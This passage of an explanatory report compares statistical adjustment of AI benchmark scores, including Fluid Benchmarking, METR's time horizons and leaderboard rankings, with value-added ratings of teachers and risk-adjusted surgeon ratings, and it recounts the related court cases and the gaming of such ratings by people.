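| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Replacing accuracy with estimated ability accounts for most of the gain in validity, but it improves stability much less. With 500 random items, it even made the scores slightly more erratic. The smoother curve comes from choosing items to suit each checkpoint. This helps to explain why an earlier critique by Madaan and colleagues found that methods based on item response theory increased the variation between checkpoints. One of those methods, tinyBenchmarks, gave every checkpoint the same items. With 100 items, its total variation was 30.5, worse than that of plain accuracy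 on random ones.

With 500 items, random selection is nearly as valid as Fluid Benchmarking, but Fluid Benchmarking's scores still vary less than half as much. Fluid Benchmarking also shows progress later into training. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while Fluid Benchmarking's ability estimate kept rising.

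The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, the method needed about 20 items at the start but more than 80 midway through. Using a fixed number therefore means testing some checkpoints on more items than necessary and measuring others too imprecisely.

Low total variation is a good sign only if true ability rises smoothly. If the model really did get worse for a while during training, an accurate test would show the dip and so have higher total variation. It is similarly hard to tell from school data whether a school had a bad year or was badly measured. A developer can retest the suspect checkpoint on other well-matched items, and if the dip appears there too, it is probably real.

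The fixed difficulties will also go out of date. Every item that all 102 AI models got wrong has in effect the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't reliably distinguish between AI models that are better than all 102. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* recommends updating the difficulties regularly. An update can shift the scale, though, so the evaluator should recalculate old checkpoints' scores before comparing them with new ones. The experiments cover only pretraining, so they don't show how well the method works during reinforcement learning.

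### How few items can change the leader?

The top of a ranking can depend on a few items. When two AI models answer the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap between their scores. Suppose X solves 400 of 500 items and Y solves 395, with 45 solved only by X and 40 only by Y. Removing six of the 45 items that only X solved would put Y ahead, although those six are only 1.2% of the test.

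Someone would have to pick those six items deliberately, and removing a different six wouldn't necessarily change the ranking. A fairer check is to estimate how often the ranking would reverse on 500 new items of the same kind. The standard error of X's 1-point lead is about 1.8 points, so if X's true lead is 1 point, Y would still score higher about 29% of the time.

Mislabelled questions can change which of two closely matched AI models scores higher. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in random samples of 100 from MMLU, and each one can move the gap between two models by a point. The paper's method, Fluid Benchmarking, selected only 0.01 per 100, because mislabelled questions tend to have shallow slopes and so provide little information.

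Leaderboards based on people's votes work in much the same way. Suppose two AI models each face the same opponents 20,000 times, and one wins 12,000 contests while the other wins 11,998. Their order would reverse if three voters switched their votes from the leader to its opponents.

Difficulty adjustment adds another source of instability, because the order of two AI models can also depend on a third model's answers. In the earlier linking example, if the hard set had 100 items, more than ten extra correct answers from C would have put A ahead of B.

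## How much do results depend on the adjustment method?

Two reasonable adjustment methods usually rank teachers or AI models in much the same order, but they can differ on which ones fall below a cut-off and how to rank two with close scores. The estimates themselves can also change a lot. In March 2026, the evaluator METR corrected one statistical mistake, and some of its recent results fell by up to 20%. Estimated rates of progress tend to change less than results for individual AI models.

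### Adding what teachers know about their pupils

A specification is one choice of variables, functional form and data for an adjustment. *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores* (Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya, 2026) compares two specifications that differ in one variable. On the day of the state exam, before anyone knew the results, teachers in North Carolina placed each pupil at one of four levels. About 40% of these judgements differed from the level the pupil reached.

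Some of those differences must be teachers' mistakes, but they also help predict this year's scores. If last year's teacher placed a pupil one SD above their test score, the pupil scored about 0.17 SDs higher in maths this year than the school's records would predict. The judgement is a safe control, like last year's test score, because it was made before the current teacher taught the pupil.

Leaving it out caused a forecast bias of only 1.1% in maths and 3.1% in reading. Adding it still moved about 10% of the maths teachers and 14% of the reading teachers in the bottom tenth out of that group. Aucejo and colleagues report much more movement in the lowest 5%, where only 67.4% of maths teachers and 63% of reading teachers stayed.

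Those last two figures are hard to reconcile with the others. If ratings follow a bell curve, the changes in individual ratings imply that the old and new ratings correlate at about 0.99 in maths and 0.98 in reading. With correlations that high, about 11% of the teachers in the lowest 5% would leave that group in maths and 16% in reading, instead of 33% and 37%. The smaller figures probably better reflect how much this one variable matters.

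### High correlations and individual cases

Even a correlation of 0.95 leaves room for many disagreements near a cut-off. This table shows the share of people in the lowest group under one specification who would not be in it under the other, if both sets of ratings follow a bell curve:

| Correlation between specifications | Lowest 20% | Lowest 10% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25% | 31% | 36% |
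| 0.95 | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 10% | 12% |

With a correlation of 0.95, a teacher's two ratings typically differ by about 0.3 SDs. That hardly matters for a teacher in the middle of the range, but the cutoffs for the lowest 5% and the lowest 10% are only 0.36 SDs apart, so a typical change can move a teacher most of the way from one to the other. The correlation is high mainly because both specifications separate very good teachers from very bad ones, a distinction that is rarely in dispute.

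By the same arithmetic, if two adjustment methods correlated at 0.95 across 146 hospitals (the number in Nicholl and colleagues' English data), they would disagree about roughly three of the 15 with the worst results.

### METR's time horizon

The best-documented AI example is the time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that an AI model should complete half the time. It is not how long the AI model works, since AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

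To find the horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts each task several times. For each AI model separately, METR fits an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In March 2026 the leading AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

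This method is related to item response theory and bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it. The result is in hours, which readers can interpret, but the formula assigns the same difficulty to every four-hour task.

There is little data for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. The margins of error are wide as a result. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

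### One mistake and eleven other curves

In a March 2026 note, METR explained the mistake and tested how much its other choices mattered. The program had penalized steep curves, a form of shrinkage that pulled every slope toward zero. There was no good reason to do this, because a slope of zero would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones. For a strong AI model that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the horizon. Removing the penalty reduced horizons by up to 20%.

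Very easy tasks can distort the curve in a similar way. The formula predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few careless failures there weigh heavily in the fit and flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

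METR then tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve:

| What changes | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| The slope | One slope shared by all AI models |
| The highest possible success rate | A ceiling of 99.5%; the same ceiling with extra variation between tasks |
| The shape of the curve | A Cauchy curve, which allows more failures on easy tasks; a Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis |
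| The penalty for surprising results | The logistic and Cauchy curves, fitted by squared error |
| The use of a formula at all | Local regression; a smooth curve that can only fall; isotonic regression, also limited to falling; a rolling average of tasks of similar length |

For Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Estimates for most other AI models varied less because their horizons were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks. Nearly all the alternative estimates stayed within METR's original margin of error, partly because that margin is wide.

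METR compared the curves by holding out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The curve with a shared slope predicted them best. It gives a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours for Opus 4.6, a third less than the standard curve gives.

Errors in the human times also affect results. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore likely include many whose times are overestimates, and AI models get too much credit for completing those tasks.

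METR estimated the size of this effect by adding further noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extending the trend backwards to zero noise. These are the results for Opus 4.6, with the uncorrected horizons worked out from METR's percentages:

| Curve | 50% horizon | After the noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
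| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The four curves nearly agree after the correction, but the correction is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

The choice of tasks had an equally large effect. When METR dropped the tasks it had published, most AI models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks, caused almost all of this drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

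### What does an 80% horizon mean?

An 80% horizon of one hour could mean that an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, or that it would succeed on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks picked at random. These claims differ whenever tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Suppose tasks of one length fall into three equal groups, and an AI model succeeds on 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Its success rate on the typical task is 80%, but its average is only 65%. The hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones can raise it, because success cannot go above 100%. The two rates can agree when the typical task's rate is 50%, since rates of 95%, 50% and 5% average 50%.

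Tasks that take people about the same time can vary widely in difficulty for an AI model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty can estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time either on a task of typical difficulty or on average across random tasks. The 80% horizon for typical tasks will be longer. METR's standard curve pools all tasks of each length, so its 80% horizon is closer to the average across random tasks, which is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a new task.

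Another weakness of METR's 80% figure is that two parameters have to describe the whole curve. If an AI model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve may flatten and the model's 80% horizon may fall. METR therefore warns against treating the 80% horizon as independent evidence and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

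METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted more flexible curves to METR's results for 26 AI models. They let the data determine how difficulty depends on human time, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Their curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's formula did, even with a shared slope.

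Difficulty for AI models barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. An AI model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flat stretch may be specific to these 228 tasks, but it does show that hours, though a convenient unit, are not an even scale of ability.

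The growth rate of time horizons depends less on the estimates of human times than the horizons themselves do. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than average by the usual difference between individuals, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

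For similar reasons, the choice of curve has little effect on the trend. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee noted that many different curves still give exponential growth.

However, errors that grow with task length would not cancel. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, doubling every four months. If the times for the long tasks are twice what they should be, the true rise is from 1 hour to 4, and the doubling time is six months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to its strongest people, which would cause one such error. Others are possible because few long tasks have measured times.

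By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its next update, appeared on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The old suite could not have supported that estimate because it had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

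The update also added more open-ended work, on which AI models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. A single time horizon for verifiable and open-ended tasks would depend heavily on how many of each the suite contained.

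### Items that are harder for some AI models than others

All these methods assume that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone who attempts it. That assumption fails when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly, which test designers call differential item functioning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which examines a safety benchmark, notes that a gap between two groups' averages is not enough to show it. OpenAI's models passed 86.6% of the items on average and Anthropic's passed 88.9%, but that gap could reflect a real difference in ability. The test is whether models from the two companies with the same overall ability perform differently on a particular item.

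Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 AI models the same questions in several languages. They aligned the scales using the questions whose difficulty rankings changed least, then looked for others that became harder or easier than the change of language could explain. Compared with English, 48.3% of questions shifted significantly in difficulty on a maths benchmark and 31.8% on a general-knowledge one. The chance of a correct answer on these questions changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

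A difficulty estimate from English may be badly wrong for the same question in Swahili, where 69% of the general-knowledge items shifted in difficulty. All the AI models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might be less affected by awkward translations. If translation makes every item equally harder, the method also cannot distinguish that from lower ability in the language.

That blind spot matters for *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI models know more about a culture when questioned in its own language. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a question is equally hard in every language and put about 80 AI models on one scale. The models did better in English on questions that need no cultural knowledge, but on local culture that gap was smaller or reversed. Subtracting one gap from the other, they found an advantage for the local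 language in 98% of cases, averaging about 0.75 log-odds units.

Translation could have produced some of this advantage. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both errors enlarge the apparent advantage. An effect of under 0.4 units in each direction would account for all of it. However, native speakers checked the cultural translations, and AI models built in a region showed a larger advantage in that region's language. Translation alone would not explain that difference, since every AI model answered the same translations.

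Items can also favour particular families of AI models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five benchmarks, using public AI models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They kept the half of each benchmark that varied least between families, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, and used it to rescore AI models that had not been used to choose it. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

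The overall rankings hardly changed, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped, selected half | Close pairs that swapped, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
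| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Random halves reverse the order of some closely scored models because they contain fewer items. In four of the five benchmarks, the selected half reversed far more pairs than random halves did. Some of the extra reversals were between models from the same family, so favouritism between families explains only part of the excess. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, which makes the problem hard to correct with a simple bonus or penalty.

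### Why one scale depends on the item mix

When AI models have different strengths, no single ability score can rank them correctly for every purpose. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examined 1,348 AI models on BIG-Bench Hard and found that similar overall accuracy concealed different patterns of success across tasks. Take two invented AI models:

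| | Coding items | Maths items |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 70% | 70% |

P and Q tie on an even mix of maths and coding items. On any other mix, P leads if there are more coding items, and Q leads if there are more maths items. Difficulty adjustment can't resolve this, because maths appears 20 points harder than coding in P's results but equally hard in Q's.

An evaluator could drop the items on which AI models differ most after allowing for overall ability. This makes sense if the differences come from a bad translation or a leaked answer, but if one model is better at maths, dropping the items removes information a buyer may want. Zheng and Yang therefore say that their statistic does not show that an item is unfair.

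### What data can settle

Evaluators can settle some disputes about method by checking how well each method predicts results they held back. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible measure of difficulty does better on this test, as does a shared slope for METR's curves. Experiments or training records can settle factual questions, such as whether an AI model had seen the published tasks.

Better predictions are not always a reason to change the adjustment method. Adding the developer's name to a rating formula might improve its predictions, but it would also remove some of the difference the evaluator wants to measure between AI models.

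Other choices determine what is being measured. METR could time top engineers instead of skilled contractors, which would shorten the human times. It could also average the human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, which it estimates would raise them by about 25%. No set of results can show which choice is correct, because each compares AI models with people in a slightly different way.

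Of these choices, the kind of work to include affects results most. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. By comparison, the eleven alternative curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

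## What happens when adjusted scores have high stakes?

High stakes give people a reason to change what goes into an adjusted score, such as which patients a surgeon accepts or which version of an AI model a developer submits. They also make errors more harmful. Some US teachers challenged their ratings in court. Teacher evaluation reforms there did not measurably raise pupils' achievement on average, although the system in Washington, DC, seems to have improved teaching.

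### How ratings came to affect jobs

Before the reforms that began in 2009, principals rated nearly all US teachers satisfactory, and the ratings had few consequences. By 2015, teachers rated ineffective were eligible for dismissal in 28 states, according to Education Week (2015). NCTQ counted 23 states that required districts to consider performance in tenure decisions. Most of the new ratings combined pupils' growth with classroom observations.

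Few teachers lost their jobs under the new evaluation systems. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) cite research showing that under 1% of teachers received an unsatisfactory rating. States that linked ratings to pay often offered bonuses of a few hundred to a thousand dollars and set requirements so low that most teachers qualified.

Houston's school district went much further. From 2012 to 2014 it based half of a teacher's appraisal on pupils' performance, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, and judged principals partly on whether it met that goal. In each school year from 2011 to 2014, between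 20% and 25% of the teachers it considered ineffective left.

### Lederman v. King

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. Her growth score fell from 14 out of 20 in 2012–13 to 1 in 2013–14, which changed her rating from "Effective" to "Ineffective". Yet her pupils' results had barely changed. In the first year, 68.75% met the state standard in maths and the same share did in English. In the second, 72.2% did so in maths and 61.1% in English, about twice the state average. She sued because the state offered no way to appeal.

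The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Of her 32 pupils, 26 had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. Among the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier scores, 85 were rated Effective or better and only 3 Ineffective. Those ratings are a fair answer to the claim that teachers of strong pupils could not get good ratings, but they do not explain why one teacher's score fell by 13 points.

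Part of the trouble was that her pupils already scored near the top of the test. One had scored 394 in third-grade maths, and the state's formula predicted 399 for fourth grade. The pupil answered 64 of 66 questions correctly but scored 377, 22 points below the prediction, which gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that child. Any benchmark that AI models have nearly mastered has the same weakness.

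The judge set aside her score and rating as "arbitrary and capricious". In *Matter of Lederman v King*, McDonough (2016) gave five grounds:

- convincing evidence of bias against teachers whose pupils score very high or very low;
- her small class, with its large share of high scorers;
- the inability of high scorers to show as much growth as others;
- the unexplained fall from 14 to 1;
- fixed quotas for each rating, which he considered the most telling point.

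Under those quotas, 7% of teachers had to be rated Ineffective even if every pupil in the state improved.

McDonough overturned one teacher's score but declined to rule on the whole system, because the state had already created an appeal process and suspended the use of these scores in employment decisions for four years. Education Week also pointed out that New York used growth percentiles, which rank each pupil's progress, and not a value-added model in the strict sense. Lederman complained in her reply that the calculation was not transparent, but the judge did not cite this as a ground for the ruling.

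### The Houston teachers' case

Secrecy was a central issue in Houston, where the district used SAS's commercial version of Sanders's method and SAS treated its program and formulas as trade secrets. Neither the teachers nor the district could see them, and the district did not check the results. Rothstein, an expert witness for the teachers, had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

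The district divided each teacher's estimated effect by its standard error and sorted the results into five categories. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average, and the district defined them as ineffective. Suppose two teachers each have an estimated effect of −0.10. If the first has a standard error of 0.04 and the second 0.06, the first scores −2.5 and falls into the lowest category, while the second scores −1.7 and stays out of it. A small error in the estimated effect or the standard error could therefore change whether a teacher was labeled ineffective.

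Correcting a mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that changing one score would require reanalyzing the whole district, which would cost money and might change everybody else's score. The judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had been dismissed over drug tests. An appeals court had sided with the controllers because nobody had kept the urine samples, so they could not run their own tests. Smith held that Houston's teachers likewise had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were calculated correctly. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not dismiss teachers based on calculations they could not check.

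This pretrial ruling let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go ahead but rejected their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. Smith wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Rothstein himself had agreed under questioning that there was fairly good evidence of a correlation between the scores and teachers' effects on test results.

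The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union statement that Ravitch (2017) republished. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

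Like Houston's scores, AI ratings calculated by estimating ability and difficulty together depend on the results of every model in the calculation. A developer who doubts a rating needs all of those results to check it. An evaluator can publish them, along with the program that calculates the ratings, without publishing the test items, which developers could use for training.

### What the statisticians advised

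The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) urged caution but did not oppose the models. It recommended that officials report the uncertainty in every rating and check how much ratings change under other statistical models. It warned that the ratings usually measure correlation and may credit or blame teachers for the effects of other influences. It also warned that rankings could discourage teachers from working together or from taking jobs in certain schools.

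The statement attributes between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. The association explicitly rejected reading this as proof that teachers hardly matter. Because these are shares of variance, 1% corresponds to a teacher-effect SD of 0.10 and 14% to one of about 0.37. The earlier shrinkage example used an SD of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

Chetty and colleagues replied that the association had cited no research and might have overlooked the best of it. They pointed to two experiments and two teacher-switching studies as evidence that ratings mainly reflect teachers' causal effects. They also argued that ratings from different reasonable specifications usually correlate well above 0.90. In response to the 1% to 14% figure, they estimated that one year with a teacher in the top 5% rather than an average one raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by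 more than $50,000.

The two sides disagreed less about the effects of high stakes. The association noted that the supporting studies came from districts where the stakes were low, so the results might not hold once teachers' jobs depended on the ratings. Chetty and colleagues agreed that teachers might respond to high stakes by teaching to the test or cheating, and that nobody yet had enough evidence to know how serious this was. A rating can have almost no forecast bias while nobody has a reason to manipulate it, then become much less accurate once people do.

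### Washington's IMPACT system

The strongest evidence that high stakes can help comes from IMPACT, which Washington's public schools introduced in 2009. It scored each teacher from 100 to 400. During its first three years, the consequences were as follows:

| Score | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
| 175–249 | Minimally effective | Dismissal unless the next rating was higher |
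| 250–349 | Effective | None |
| 350 or more | Highly effective | Bonus of up to $25,000; a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year after two such ratings in a row |

*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) used a regression-discontinuity design to compare teachers just above and just below these cutoffs. A teacher with 249 points and one with 251 are probably about equally good, but only the first faced dismissal. If later results jump at the cutoff, the threat of dismissal is the likely cause.

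The threat of dismissal made teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, a relative increase of more than 50%. Those who stayed raised their IMPACT scores by 0.27 teacher-level standard deviations. At the upper cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise increased scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

These results cover only teachers close to the two lines, so they don't measure IMPACT's effect on the whole workforce. They also measure improvement by IMPACT's own score, which a teacher could raise by learning what observers look for, without pupils learning more. Two of a teacher's five observations normally came from experts outside the school, which limited how much a sympathetic principal could raise the score.

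IMPACT is also weak evidence about value-added ratings in particular, because more than 80% of general teachers had no such rating. Value-added ratings made up half the score for maths and reading teachers in grades 4 to 8, but for most teachers, classroom observations made up three quarters of the score.

The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the federal government, decided that the 2013 paper did not meet its standards because it left out information needed to check whether the teachers on each side of a line were comparable. This reporting fault does not show that the results were wrong. Dee and Wyckoff published the same main estimates in a journal in 2015, and a follow-up, *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, again found that an immediate threat of dismissal led more low-rated teachers to leave.

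Bonuses alone have a poorer record. Dee and Wyckoff describe a three-year experiment in Nashville in which randomly chosen maths teachers could earn up to $15,000 if their pupils did well. The bonuses had no detectable effect on test scores.

### The national results

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, introduced new evaluation systems at different times. Bleiberg and colleagues used these differences in timing to compare changes in test scores after a state's reform with changes over the same years in states that had not yet reformed or never did. Their data cover grades 3 to 8 in nearly every US school district from 2009 to 2018.

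They found no effect on average. The published version by Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) rules out gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in achievement and 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrolment. The working paper reports similar results on a national test that had no stakes for schools, so teaching to the state tests is unlikely to have distorted the finding.

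Earlier simulations suggested that dismissing 10% to 20% of teachers in their first years would raise achievement by 0.01 to 0.02 SDs. The published limit of 0.017 excludes only the upper part of that range. Few states dismissed many teachers, so the study is better evidence about the reforms states carried out than about large-scale dismissal.

The average may also hide successes. NCTQ had named two states and four districts as having exemplary systems, and Bleiberg and colleagues estimate gains there of 0.09 SDs in maths and 0.07 in English. But NCTQ chose these places partly because their results had improved, so later evidence of improvement is much less informative. States with more of the recommended design features did no better than others.

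*Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026) blames poor implementation rather than poor design, citing gains in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington. This explanation is plausible, since many districts gave principals the extra work of evaluation without extra staff, but it is hard to test because any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. Teachers' job satisfaction and sense of security fell after the reforms, and their pay did not rise to compensate.

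### How states use the ratings now

States have continued to drop the requirement. NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* lists 21 states and Washington, DC, that do not require evaluations to include pupils' growth. Illinois joined them in July 2025, after its House voted 92 to 21 for repeal (Chalkbeat, *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores*, 2025). Districts there may still use growth data. A 2026 bill from the Illinois General Assembly removes the growth component where a district and its teachers cannot agree on it and no existing contract includes it. New York has also ended its requirement, according to Newsday. Colorado cut the weight of pupils' growth from 50% to 30%.

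Texas has raised the stakes, mainly through rewards. Its merit-pay programme gives teachers in the top 5% between $12,000 and $32,000, based on pupils' growth and classroom observations. Education Week reported that about 25,000 teachers received performance bonuses in 2025, up from fewer than 3,000 five years earlier, though there was no statewide evidence yet of the effect on pupils. In December 2026 the state kept national certification as another way to qualify (Edison, 2026, *Texas keeps national certification included in teacher pay program*).

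California Insider reported that Houston's school district, now under state control, planned to pay teachers between $64,000 and $101,000 depending on their effectiveness, starting in the 2026–27 school year. Teachers with unsatisfactory ratings can again lose their jobs.

### Surgeons who can choose their patients

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons can see risks the adjustment leaves out, such as frailty, so they can improve their ratings by turning away patients who are more likely to die than the formula predicts.

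Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. For 90 of them, the predicted and true risks of death are both 2%. The other 10 are frail, with a predicted risk of 4% and a true risk of 10%. The surgeon can expect 2.8 deaths against a prediction of 2.2, a ratio of 1.27. Without the frail patients, the ratio would be exactly 1, so the surgeon's rating would improve by more than a fifth with no change in skill.

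In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this behaviour in New York and in Pennsylvania, which had a similar programme. They compared older heart-attack patients there with those in other states, before and after the scores were published. They counted all heart-attack patients, including those who never had surgery, so surgeons could not improve the result by refusing patients.

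They found that bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse outcomes and higher costs. They concluded that the ratings had done more harm than good in the short run. By contrast, Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found no sign that older patients in New York had lost access to surgery, and their death rates after it had fallen. However, that comparison includes only people who had an operation, so it is more exposed to selection.

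Hospitals can also record the patients they accept as sicker than they are, which is known as upcoding. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of New York's bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Some of this increase may have come from better record-keeping, but upcoding would also raise the recorded share.

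Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with a predicted risk of 2% each, and 6 die. Expected deaths are 4, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5. If the hospital records lung disease in 50 of these patients, and that diagnosis doubles their predicted risk, expected deaths rise to 5 and the ratio falls to 1.2. If every hospital does this, lung disease starts to look less dangerous, because many of the people recorded as having it are fairly healthy. The next version of the risk formula will then give too little credit to an honest hospital that treats severe cases.

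### The Leaderboard Illusion

AI developers advertise their positions on public rankings, and a high position can attract customers and investors. For several years the best-known ranking was Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A formula much like the one-parameter model turns the votes into ratings that adjust for each opponent's strength.

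Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some developers had large advantages on LMArena. The site let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all LMArena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7%.

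Privately testing several versions of an AI model and publishing only the highest rating helps a developer even when the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each have a rating with a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one AI model, the copies received ratings 17 points apart.

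Training on Arena data also helps. When Singh and colleagues trained an AI model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on a general-knowledge test did not improve, which suggests it had learned what Arena's users like rather than becoming more capable overall.

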